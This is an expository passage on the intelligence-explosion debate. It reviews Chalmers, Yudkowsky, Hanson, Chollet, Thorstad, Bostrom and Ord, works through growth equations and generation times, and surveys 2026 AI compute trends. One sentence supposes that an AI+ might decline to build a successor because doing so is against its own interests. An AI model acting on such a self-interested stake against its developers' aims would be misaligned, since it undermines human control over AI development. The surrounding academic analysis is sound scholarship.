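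Because of undecidability, no program can check, for every possible successor, whether that successor will behave as intended. An AI system that required such a general test could never improve itself, but a system could instead choose designs that are easier to check. In 2009 researchers completed a computer-checked proof that the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification. Nobody has done anything comparable for a large neural network, so developers rely on tests, which can miss faults. A self-improving system that relied on tests could also miss a fault and adopt a change that sets it back.

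### What kind of superintelligence is impossible

These results rule out an all-knowing machine. No machine could settle every mathematical question, learn equally well in every conceivable world, or always outguess an equally capable rival. If current estimates of the atmosphere's limits are right, no machine could predict whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon next year. A superintelligence would still have to guess and run experiments, and it would sometimes be wrong.

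How far a machine could surpass people depends on how close people already are to the best possible performance, which varies by task. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever beat a careful player. Weather forecasts are already useful up to about ten days ahead, out of a possible fourteen or so. But in chess the best programs now beat every human player easily, and in mathematics nobody has found any sign that people are near the limit.

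## The argument from human-level machines to an intelligence explosion

Complexity theory does not rule out machines that far surpass people at research, but it cannot show whether human-level machines would lead to them, or how quickly. Good was certain that they would. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) split Good's reasoning into separate premises, so that a critic would have to say which one is false.

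### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
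4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument has the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows AI+ to take thirty years to become AI++, although few people would call that an explosion. Chalmers expects the later steps to go faster, because AI+ would probably run on much faster hardware than a brain.

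He supports the first premise by claiming that the brain is a machine, which engineers could eventually simulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. In reply to Penrose and Dreyfus, he argues that even if they are right, engineers could in principle build a machine that uses whatever process the brain relies on, though that machine might not be an ordinary computer.

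The second premise depends on how people first produce AI. Chalmers argues that they will use an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. But programmers can improve almost any program, and Chalmers expects that they will be able to improve learning algorithms too.

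*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects that this confuses being good at a task with being able to get better at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but that had not improved deep learning itself. Learning algorithms also often reach a limit that no adjustment removes. The example was fair at the time, but today's AI systems can write programs, which a speech recogniser cannot do. The second premise also does not require machines to improve themselves, because human researchers could extend the method.

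### The proportionality thesis

The argument gets from AI+ to AI++ by repeating one step, in which each system designs a more intelligent one. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creators. The series continues until it reaches superintelligence if a designer that is better by δ can always create a system that is better by at least δ than anything the designer's own creator could make. Chalmers calls this condition the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

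Small changes to this assumption have large effects. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations produce more than a hundredfold gain. If the gain starts at 10 per cent but halves with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The thesis therefore has to hold long enough for large gains to accumulate, though not forever.

Chalmers's evidence for proportional gains is thin. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out that this example comes from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It is therefore weak evidence about whether gains would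 stay proportional through a long series of improvements.

Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. Chalmers could replace "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout, but the example would then fail for other reasons. Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievements suggest that the gap in design ability between him and an average person was not small.

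Thorstad is right about Turing, and without that example the proportionality thesis is plausible but still needs evidence. The conflation matters less for a machine that developers train and test on AI research, because they can measure its design ability directly instead of inferring it from general intelligence.

Chalmers gives a second version of the argument that does not rely on the concept of intelligence. It requires one ability, such as programming, for which every gain brings at least a proportional gain in the power to create systems with that ability. For the result to matter, gains in this ability must also lead to gains in others. A machine might become brilliant at programming without getting much better at curing diseases or making peace, and Chalmers treats this possibility as a separate obstacle.

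He also considers whether people might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, or unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, but he finds both obstacles unlikely. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but he thinks the most likely reason for an explosion not to happen is that somebody chooses to prevent it. Governments might forbid the research, or an AI+ might realise that creating a successor was against its own interests.

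### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the proportionality thesis as a question about investment. If an AI system uses its intellectual work to make itself more intelligent, how much additional intellectual work does it get in return?

He illustrates this with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes.

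The reaction grew that slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons appeared after a delay, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If *k* had been 1.0006 with the immediate neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Growth therefore depends on both the return from each round and how long the round takes. Software improvements could drive a much faster explosion than new chips because each round is shorter.

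Yudkowsky describes what might happen at different values of *k*. If each gain in performance needs exponentially more computing power, self-improvement stalls. A million machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann would then accomplish only a little more than one such machine. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. If it is well above 1, the first system to pass the threshold improves very quickly.

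He favours the last possibility. People have reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers for thousands of years, but they have never been able to use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself. He also argues from evolution that better minds do not become exponentially harder to produce. The change from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

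Yudkowsky admits that the evolutionary comparison is very simplified. Brains also grew a great deal over those periods, so some of the improvement came from more hardware rather than better design. His point about reinvestment is stronger, because AI does differ from earlier technologies in this respect. But it does not give a value for *k*, and he accepts that nobody understands intelligence well enough to calculate one the way the physicist Enrico Fermi could for uranium.

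### Innovation by many hands

In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that progress comes mostly from many small innovations across different firms and fields, and much less from single brilliant insights. To outpace the rest of the world, an AI project would therefore have to innovate more than everyone else combined, and it would usually do better to trade with others and adopt their improvements. Yudkowsky summarizes Hanson's view as holding that no single AI system would matter much compared with an economy of seven billion people, though he says Hanson has not confirmed this summary.

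This counts against the idea that one machine will suddenly overtake everyone, but not against rapid growth. Hanson himself has predicted that once machines could replace skilled workers, the world economy would double in between a month and a year, compared with more than twenty years at present. An explosion also does not need a single great insight, because a company that ran hundreds of thousands of AI researchers could produce many small innovations itself.

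François Chollet, who designed the original ARC test, went further in a 2017 essay called *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture. He says most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, in things such as books, tools and institutions, and that someone born with Newton's brain twenty thousand years ago could not have invented calculus. He concludes that our surroundings limit what we can do more than our brains do, so a better brain alone would achieve little. In the AI Podcast Clips interview *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he also criticises the idea of an explosion for relying on an unstated definition of intelligence.

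Yudkowsky responded in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had mocked the belief that intelligence is a kind of superpower for reshaping the environment. Yudkowsky thought this described humans well from a chimpanzee's perspective. He also noted that computers had recently become much better at Go very quickly, without anything he would call self-improvement.

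Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn to do physics, so brains matter as well as surroundings. AI systems can also draw on civilisation from the start, because they learn from its writings and use its tools. Many copies could share their results and build their own research culture. Chollet's argument is strongest where progress requires contact with the physical world, because a better mind cannot obtain the result of an experiment nobody has done.

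### Why progress might get harder

Thorstad is willing to grant that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that others expect to follow. He criticises the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds the average human's by orders of magnitude. He considers this improbable before seeing the evidence, so its defenders need unusually strong evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. For example, a well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at about 11 billion.

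His most important evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, companies developed more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but in the 2000s they developed fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

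The best-known figures on research productivity come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They compared the growth of research effort with its results in several industries, and estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. They found that research productivity in the United States economy as a whole halves about every 13 years.

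Their most striking example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Thorstad reports that research productivity in the industry fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. Chip companies kept up the same pace only by using about 18 times as many researchers, an increase of about 7 per cent a year, or a doubling about every ten years.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nobody can speed up a step that takes a tenth of a program's running time, improving everything else makes the program at most ten times faster. Physical constraints cause further delays, since transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These constraints affect current chips more than computing in general, which is still far from its physical limits.

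Finally, more computing power may bring only small gains in intelligence. Thorstad cites a 2022 survey in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration. In each field, the computing power people used grew exponentially, while performance improved at a roughly constant rate. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

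### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom combined the effort that goes into AI and the difficulty of improving it in one formula, which Thorstad quotes from *Superintelligence*:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is design effort weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose an AI system does the design work, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, a system that is twice as intelligent improves four times as fast, and growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

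Bostrom gives several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could quickly improve the first brain emulation, run a system on more hardware or train it on the whole Library of Congress. The last thing missing might be a single software insight. Thorstad accepts that some of these could bring quick early gains, but sees no reason to think the gains would last. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and is not superintelligent, and he regards the single insight as a hope without evidence.

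Bostrom appeals to history to justify the idea that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. He supposes that AI systems double in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and past software advances. The same effort would then add twice as many units of intelligence after each doubling. Thorstad replies that effort has not been constant, as the 18-fold increase shows, and that intelligence has not doubled whenever hardware did.

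Only the second reply seriously weakens Bostrom's model. At a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014. Effort rose only 18-fold, so the effort behind each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If transistors were a good measure of intelligence, the model would still predict faster-than-exponential growth. But if each *doubling* of transistors adds the same amount of intelligence, a unit of intelligence came to require 18 times as much effort.

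Whether the argument works can therefore depend on the choice of scale. Chalmers conceded that for any measure of intelligence on which his reasoning works, there is another on which it fails. Thorstad's evidence has the same weakness. Chess strength, for instance, is measured in Elo points, and every 400 points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in Elo points is an exponential rise in those odds. A better approach is to measure research instead of intelligence, by comparing how much research an improved system can do with how much the next improvement needs.

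### Harder problems and a growing workforce

Progress can speed up even as ideas become harder to find, if the research workforce grows fast enough. The number of human researchers grows slowly, but better chips or algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers at once.

The figures for Moore's law show how this could work. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took roughly 14 per cent more research than the one before. Suppose that AI systems did all the research and that each doubling of chip performance also doubled the amount they could do. Each doubling would then take 14 per cent more work, but twice as much research could be done in the same time. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take about fourteen months and the one after that about eight.

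If each doubling increased the research that AI could do by only 10 per cent, however, the time between doublings would get longer. The example is also unrealistic, because chip research needs laboratories and factories that do not multiply whenever AI improves. It shows only that progress can accelerate while research productivity falls. Thorstad does not claim otherwise, and he notes that many models of explosive growth already include falling productivity. He argues that even a slow decline would add up over many rounds of self-improvement, so defenders must show that the workforce would grow fast enough to offset it.

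The example also assumes that twice as many AI researchers would do twice as much research. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author defend the singularity hypothesis in *rebooting the singularity*. A reader of their paper questioned this assumption, arguing that identical copies would have the same blind spots and that asking a chatbot for ideas five times does not make the best idea five times as good. Davidson's co-author replied with the example of a company that could duplicate Ava, a talented researcher. Each extra person the company hired would tend to be less able than the last, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original and could learn a different speciality.

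The reader accepted that a few copies of Ava would be worth roughly that many times as much as one, but not that the same would hold for thousands. A company could reduce the problem of shared weaknesses by running several different AI models, though models trained on similar data might still have some weaknesses in common.

### Extreme and moderate explosions

Thorstad criticizes the most ambitious version of the hypothesis. He grants that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress a short way beyond present knowledge. Davidson and his co-author argue that a weak version of the hypothesis has much better support than a strong one and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but calls it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's capabilities in ways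 that matter for safety.

A moderate explosion, in which AI made research ten times faster for only a year before the gains ran out, would still be a very large event. It could happen even if Thorstad is right about every long-run obstacle. But the case for it still needs evidence that AI would take over most of the research and that the speed-up would last long enough to matter.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the proportionality thesis. Thorstad grants human-level machines for the sake of argument, and hardly anyone thinks people are already at the limit of intelligence. For progress to accelerate without further outside help, each improvement in AI must increase the amount of research AI can do by a larger factor than it increases the research needed for the next improvement. Only measurements of AI research itself, not Turing's example or the history of transistors, can establish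 whether AI meets this condition.

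## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades

An equation from the economics of growth turns the condition for accelerating progress into a comparison of two numbers. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995, and several recent models of AI progress start from it:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

*A* is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. *L* is the number of researchers, and δ sets how productive each one is.

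The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating, so economists usually take λ to be less than 1. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.4 and a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of *A* falls by about 24 per cent each time *A* doubles. As long as β is above zero, a fixed workforce can't sustain even exponential growth. Jones attributed the steady growth of modern economies to growth in the number of researchers.

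The two exponents also give the returns to research effort, *r*, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, the gain from extra researchers must cancel the loss from harder ideas. This happens when *A* grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce, so *r* = λ/β. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.5, and technology grows by about 6 per cent a year when the research workforce grows by 4 per cent a year.

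### Replacing the researchers with AI

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, each as well as a human expert, and let *A* be algorithmic efficiency. The number of AI researchers a company can run is its research compute *C* multiplied by that efficiency, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If the company's stock of chips stays fixed, C^λ is constant. The equation then becomes dA/dt = kA^p, with a growth exponent *p* = 1 + λ − β.

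When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Ideas also get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently, if *p* is above 1 or if *r* is above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the exponent as the sum of two feedback loops. The direct effect of better technology on further progress contributes 1 − β, and the effect through the AI systems that do the research contributes λ in this case. In industries such as farming and semiconductors, the first loop contributes well below 1, so acceleration depends on the second.

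Ord uses *r* for the growth exponent, called *p* here, while Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses it for the number of doublings. Both quantities have a threshold of 1, but they are equal only at the threshold or when β is 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, Forethought's *r* is 1.5 and *p* is 1.2, so using 1.5 as the exponent would predict far too fast an explosion.

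The model makes some generous assumptions. It treats thousands of AI copies like a human workforce of the same size, and it leaves out the compute that experiments need. It also uses one number for both training and running efficiency, although an algorithm that lets a system train with less compute does not always let it run with less.

However, Ord points out that the AI researchers in this model become more numerous but not cleverer. Since a company could also use them to make cleverer systems, he regards the model as something of a lower bound on what could happen.

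### Two worked cases

Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research. These values of λ and β are illustrations, not estimates. The table gives efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

| Years after the start | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 (*p* = 1.2) | Steady tripling (*p* = 1) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 (*p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 6.2 |
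| 3 | 220 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 81 | 23 |

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the first doubling of efficiency takes about seven months, and each later one takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. Because the intervals shrink by a fixed percentage, infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, about 4.5 years, when efficiency in the model becomes infinite. After about 4.1 years, the growth rate is ten times its starting value, and efficiency doubles every 23 days.

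With the values swapped, the first doubling takes about eight months and each later one takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. After 4.5 years the growth rate has halved and efficiency is 32 times its starting level, compared with about 150 times under steady tripling. But growth never stops in this model. After ten years efficiency has risen more than 300-fold, which would still be an enormous improvement in AI.

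The model reaches infinity in 1/((*p* − 1)*g*) years, where *g* is the initial growth rate (about 1.1 per year for something that triples annually). If λ were 0.51 and β 0.49, *r* would still be above 1, but the model would take about 45 years to reach infinity and 23 years just to double its growth rate. An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough for an intelligence explosion.

*r* alone doesn't determine the speed either. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, *r* is again 1.5, but the model takes nine years to reach infinity instead of four and a half. Researchers' estimates of *r* for AI software can suggest whether progress would accelerate, but predicting its pace requires a separate estimate of λ or β.

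### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Computer scientists wrote similar equations long before economists took up the subject. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years. He reasoned that it would halve every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones.

His model has two equations. In the first, the research community grows at a rate equal to annual spending on AI multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. In the second, the percentage growth in computing power per dollar is proportional to the community's size. If each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, AI equal to the whole human research community, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth about twenty-one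 and a half. Spending affects the timing surprisingly little because the falling price of computing soon outweighs it.

In Jones's terms, Solomonoff set β to zero, so he assumed that a given number of researchers always produces the same percentage improvement, however advanced computers already are. This is hard to defend because each doubling in Moore's law took more research than the last. He was also more optimistic about λ. Two human scientists can exchange only what they can put into words, but he expected the parts of a large machine to have rapid access to all the information in the others. He thought a machine with *n* times the capacity might therefore do much more than *n* times the research.

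Like Ord, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid, and he considered the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption. His actual forecast was that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold within about eleven years of AI matching the human one.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how much weaker the assumptions could be. He began with a world in which each new piece of knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Computer speed grows exponentially if a constant number of humans produce the knowledge, but the model has a singularity if computers produce it at a rate proportional to their speed.

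Moravec thought that the first assumption was too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But he still got a singularity when he assumed that computing power grew only as the square of knowledge. When he assumed that it grew in proportion to knowledge, he got exponential growth instead.

The mailing-list message *Re: Hans Moravec* quotes Hal Finney, who doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power. He expected diminishing returns, as well as losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. β and λ measure these effects. The reply was that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. Both criticisms are fair, but Jones's equation allows for diminishing returns and coordination losses and still permits a singularity if λ is larger than β.

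### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity, though it may be very distant if p is only slightly above 1. Moravec (2003) had already noticed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that this is a consequence of using a power of *A*. When he multiplied *A* by a logarithm instead, growth was faster than any exponential but *A* stayed finite at all times. When he squared the logarithm, he got a singularity again.

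The time each doubling takes explains the difference. If dA/dt is *A* log *A*, the growth rate rises by a fixed amount with each doubling, not by a fixed percentage. Successive doublings then take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 units of time, and so on. These intervals shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The first four add up to just over 2, and it takes more than 12,000 to pass 10. Growth therefore keeps accelerating, but *A* never becomes infinite in a finite time.

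Ord gives the general rule for growth of the form dA/dt = f(*A*). A small gain d*A* takes time d*A*/f(*A*), so growth is singular if f(*A*) stays positive and these times have a finite sum from the starting level to infinity.

Ord suggests that *A* log *A* might arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows, in proportion to log *A*, because researchers learn from each other's results. But if *f* has to be a continuous function like this, the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow. He concedes that a little duplicated effort or a gradual shortage of ideas could easily push the process out of that range.

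### Why the length of each round matters

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, so even the smallest gain immediately helps produce the next one. In practice, improvement comes in rounds, because researchers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord's main result is that singular growth becomes much harder to achieve once a model includes these rounds.

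Suppose that each round adds *A*² to the current level, *A*. If the level starts at 1, the next five rounds raise it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. It grows very quickly but is still finite after any given number of rounds. Under the continuous version of this rule, dA/dt = *A*², a level that starts at 1 reaches infinity in the time of a single round.

To get a singularity, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If *T*ₙ is the length of round *n* and Δ*A*ₙ is the gain it brings, his theorem states that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

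- the sum of all the *T*ₙ is finite;
- the sum of all the Δ*A*ₙ grows without limit.

The proof has three cases. If the first sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, and their finite gains add up to a finite total. If the second sum is finite, *A* never passes a certain level, however many rounds there are. If the first sum is finite and the second is infinite, all the rounds finish by a definite date, and *A* passes every level before then.

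Solomonoff's example, in which computer speed keeps doubling at intervals that halve each time, meets both conditions. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are too long because their sum grows without limit, but times of 1/n^1.01 are just short enough for the sum to be finite.

Large gains can't make up for rounds that are too long. In one of Ord's examples, round *n* takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies *A* by 2^A, but the growth is never singular. In another, round *n* takes 1/n^1.01 units of time and adds only 1/*n* to *A*, and the growth is singular.

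But the singular example grows more slowly than the other for a very long time. If time is measured in years and both start at 1, *A* in the first example has more than 600 digits after four rounds, or about two years. In the second, *A* has risen by only about 70 after fifty years, although it will be infinite after about a hundred. A process is called singular because of how it would end if nothing interfered, which tells us little about how dangerous it would be on the way.

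Doubling times can mislead for a similar reason. If each round in the *A*² example took a year, the average doubling time would be about 34 days in the fifth round and 17 days in the sixth. It would keep roughly halving, much like the intervals in Solomonoff's example, but there would be no singularity because every round would still last a year. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

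Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system might take only seconds to rewrite the software that manages its own prompts and tools, but this leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the gains would probably run out soon. A better way of training models takes months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these improvement loops, but each probably has some minimum length. So if self-improvement is strong, Ord by default expects growth to be faster than exponential but not singular.

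This result is a good reason to doubt a literal singularity, though hardly anyone expected one. It is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, which does not require anything to become infinite. For example, if each round of improvement tripled efficiency, shortening rounds from a year to a month would raise annual growth from threefold to more than 500,000-fold.

### Ceilings

Progress can also stop because there is nothing left to gain. Jones's equation has no such limit, so a modeller has to add one, usually by subtracting a term that starts tiny and grows faster than the rest. For example, subtracting k*A*²/*K* from k*A* turns exponential growth into an S-curve that levels off at *K*.

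Ord lists six kinds of ceiling. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself, which even a perfect reasoner would meet. Below that is the limit of what the available matter and energy can support, since our solar system has only one star. Engineers might also get stuck with silicon chips, even the best of which may be far worse than physics allows, or with neural networks, even the best of which may be far worse than some other algorithm on the same hardware. A shortage of training data could leave a system weak at skills that people have never put into words. Finally, progress might stall even sooner because of a weakness in the AI system that started it.

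Ord warns that an intelligence explosion might end well below the highest of these ceilings, a perfectly rational machine, and that different explosions might end at different levels.

Whether an explosion happens also depends on how far algorithms can improve before reaching a ceiling. In the accelerating case above, the growth rate rises as the fifth root of efficiency, so growing ten times as fast requires a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. If algorithms could improve only a thousandfold, growth would become at most four times as fast. With these values of λ and β, a software-driven explosion would therefore require a much larger efficiency gain than the 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026.

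### The phases of an explosion

Ord combines the minimum generation time with a ceiling to describe how an explosion might unfold. At first, humans do the research and progress is exponential. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens each generation, so the growth rate rises and progress becomes faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed, if each generation still yields roughly the same percentage gain. Eventually the gains shrink and progress levels off near the ceiling.

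Only the second phase resembles the equations with a singularity. Those equations could describe that phase well and still be wrong about what follows. The sequence is plausible, but its phases need not be distinct. If gains per round start to shrink before the rounds reach their minimum length, exponential growth at machine speed may never occur.

### What a measure of capability can hide

As the example of chess ratings showed, whether an ability grows exponentially or in a straight line can depend on the scale used to measure it. The scale matters less to whether growth is singular, because if a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. But a measure that can grow without limit may correspond to one that has a maximum. Suppose a system makes one mistake in every hundred tasks, then one in a thousand, then one in a million. The average number of tasks between mistakes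 could go to infinity on a definite date, but this would only mean that the system's reliability had reached 100 per cent. Ord compares this to a singularity in physics that disappears under a change of coordinates.

He has the same worry about METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress. It is the length of tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. An infinite time horizon would mean the system never failed at the kind of tasks METR uses. Even then, it might lack creativity or learn slowly from new examples, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute.

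Even infinite efficiency might not produce a machine better than people at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Unlimited compute would help less with tasks where nobody has a clear way to tell good work from bad.

### Why measurements today can't settle the long run

An *r* above 1 this year is evidence for acceleration now, but not for how long it will last, because λ and β may change. Cunningham and colleagues stress that feedback may be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration at one time and then weaken, producing only a growth spurt, though they add that even a spurt would be notable.

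Human population growth sped up for centuries and then slowed. Forethought estimates that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. The last of them ended in 2000 with about 6.4 billion people. If the population levels off at the projected 11 billion, it will not double again, although someone extrapolating from the trend up to 2000 could have expected an even faster doubling.

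Growth that is slowing now could also speed up later, for example if AI learned to do a step that had been holding back the rest. Ord's conditions for a singularity depend on the whole future course of growth, so no measurement over a limited period can confirm a singularity or rule it out without strong assumptions about what comes next. Even a rising growth rate is weak evidence of one. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would always be faster than exponential, but capability would never become infinite in a finite time.

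Measurement is especially hard near the threshold. With λ = 0.5 and efficiency initially tripling each year, efficiency would grow 3.1-fold in the first year if *r* is 1.1 and 2.9-fold if *r* is 0.9. The first process accelerates and the second fades, but measurements of AI progress are too rough to tell them apart in a year. Ord recommends also tracking how the returns change over time, and how far and how fast generation times are falling.

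A large speed-up would matter even if progress never accelerated again. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster and the speed-up then stays constant. There would be no singularity and no self-sustaining acceleration, but each year would bring progress that would otherwise have taken a decade. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to notice and correct problems at each level of capability.

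## How far computing hardware can grow

Most of the models of self-improvement hold the stock of chips fixed. In practice the stock has grown very quickly, and larger training runs have driven much of the recent progress in AI. A company with more chips can train bigger systems and run more copies of them, even with the same software.

Computing power grows when each chip does more or when buyers get more chips, which usually means spending more. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49-fold a year. Spending must therefore have grown about 1.7-fold a year, contributing slightly more to the total growth than better chips have.

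Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives a recent example of computing power growing through both more chips and better chips. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the chip company Broadcom increased its shipments of Google's AI chip, the TPU, by about 65 per cent, to roughly 800,000. The total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, so the average chip was about 1.2 times as powerful.

The compute that goes into training the leading language models has grown faster than chip sales:

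| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales because developers use a larger share of the world's chips in a single run and let runs last longer. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an analysis that attributes 40 per cent of the growth in training compute to more chips, 27 per cent to better chips and 33 per cent to longer runs.

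Analysts often measure data centres in "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The largest sites now draw nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million American homes. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, it would reach about 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by then, so growth will slow unless another site overtakes Hyperion.

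### Why chips improve differently now

Chip makers used to improve their products mainly by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating. The power a transistor uses falls with the square of its size, so halving its length and width cuts the power to a quarter. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* why improving chips this way has become harder.

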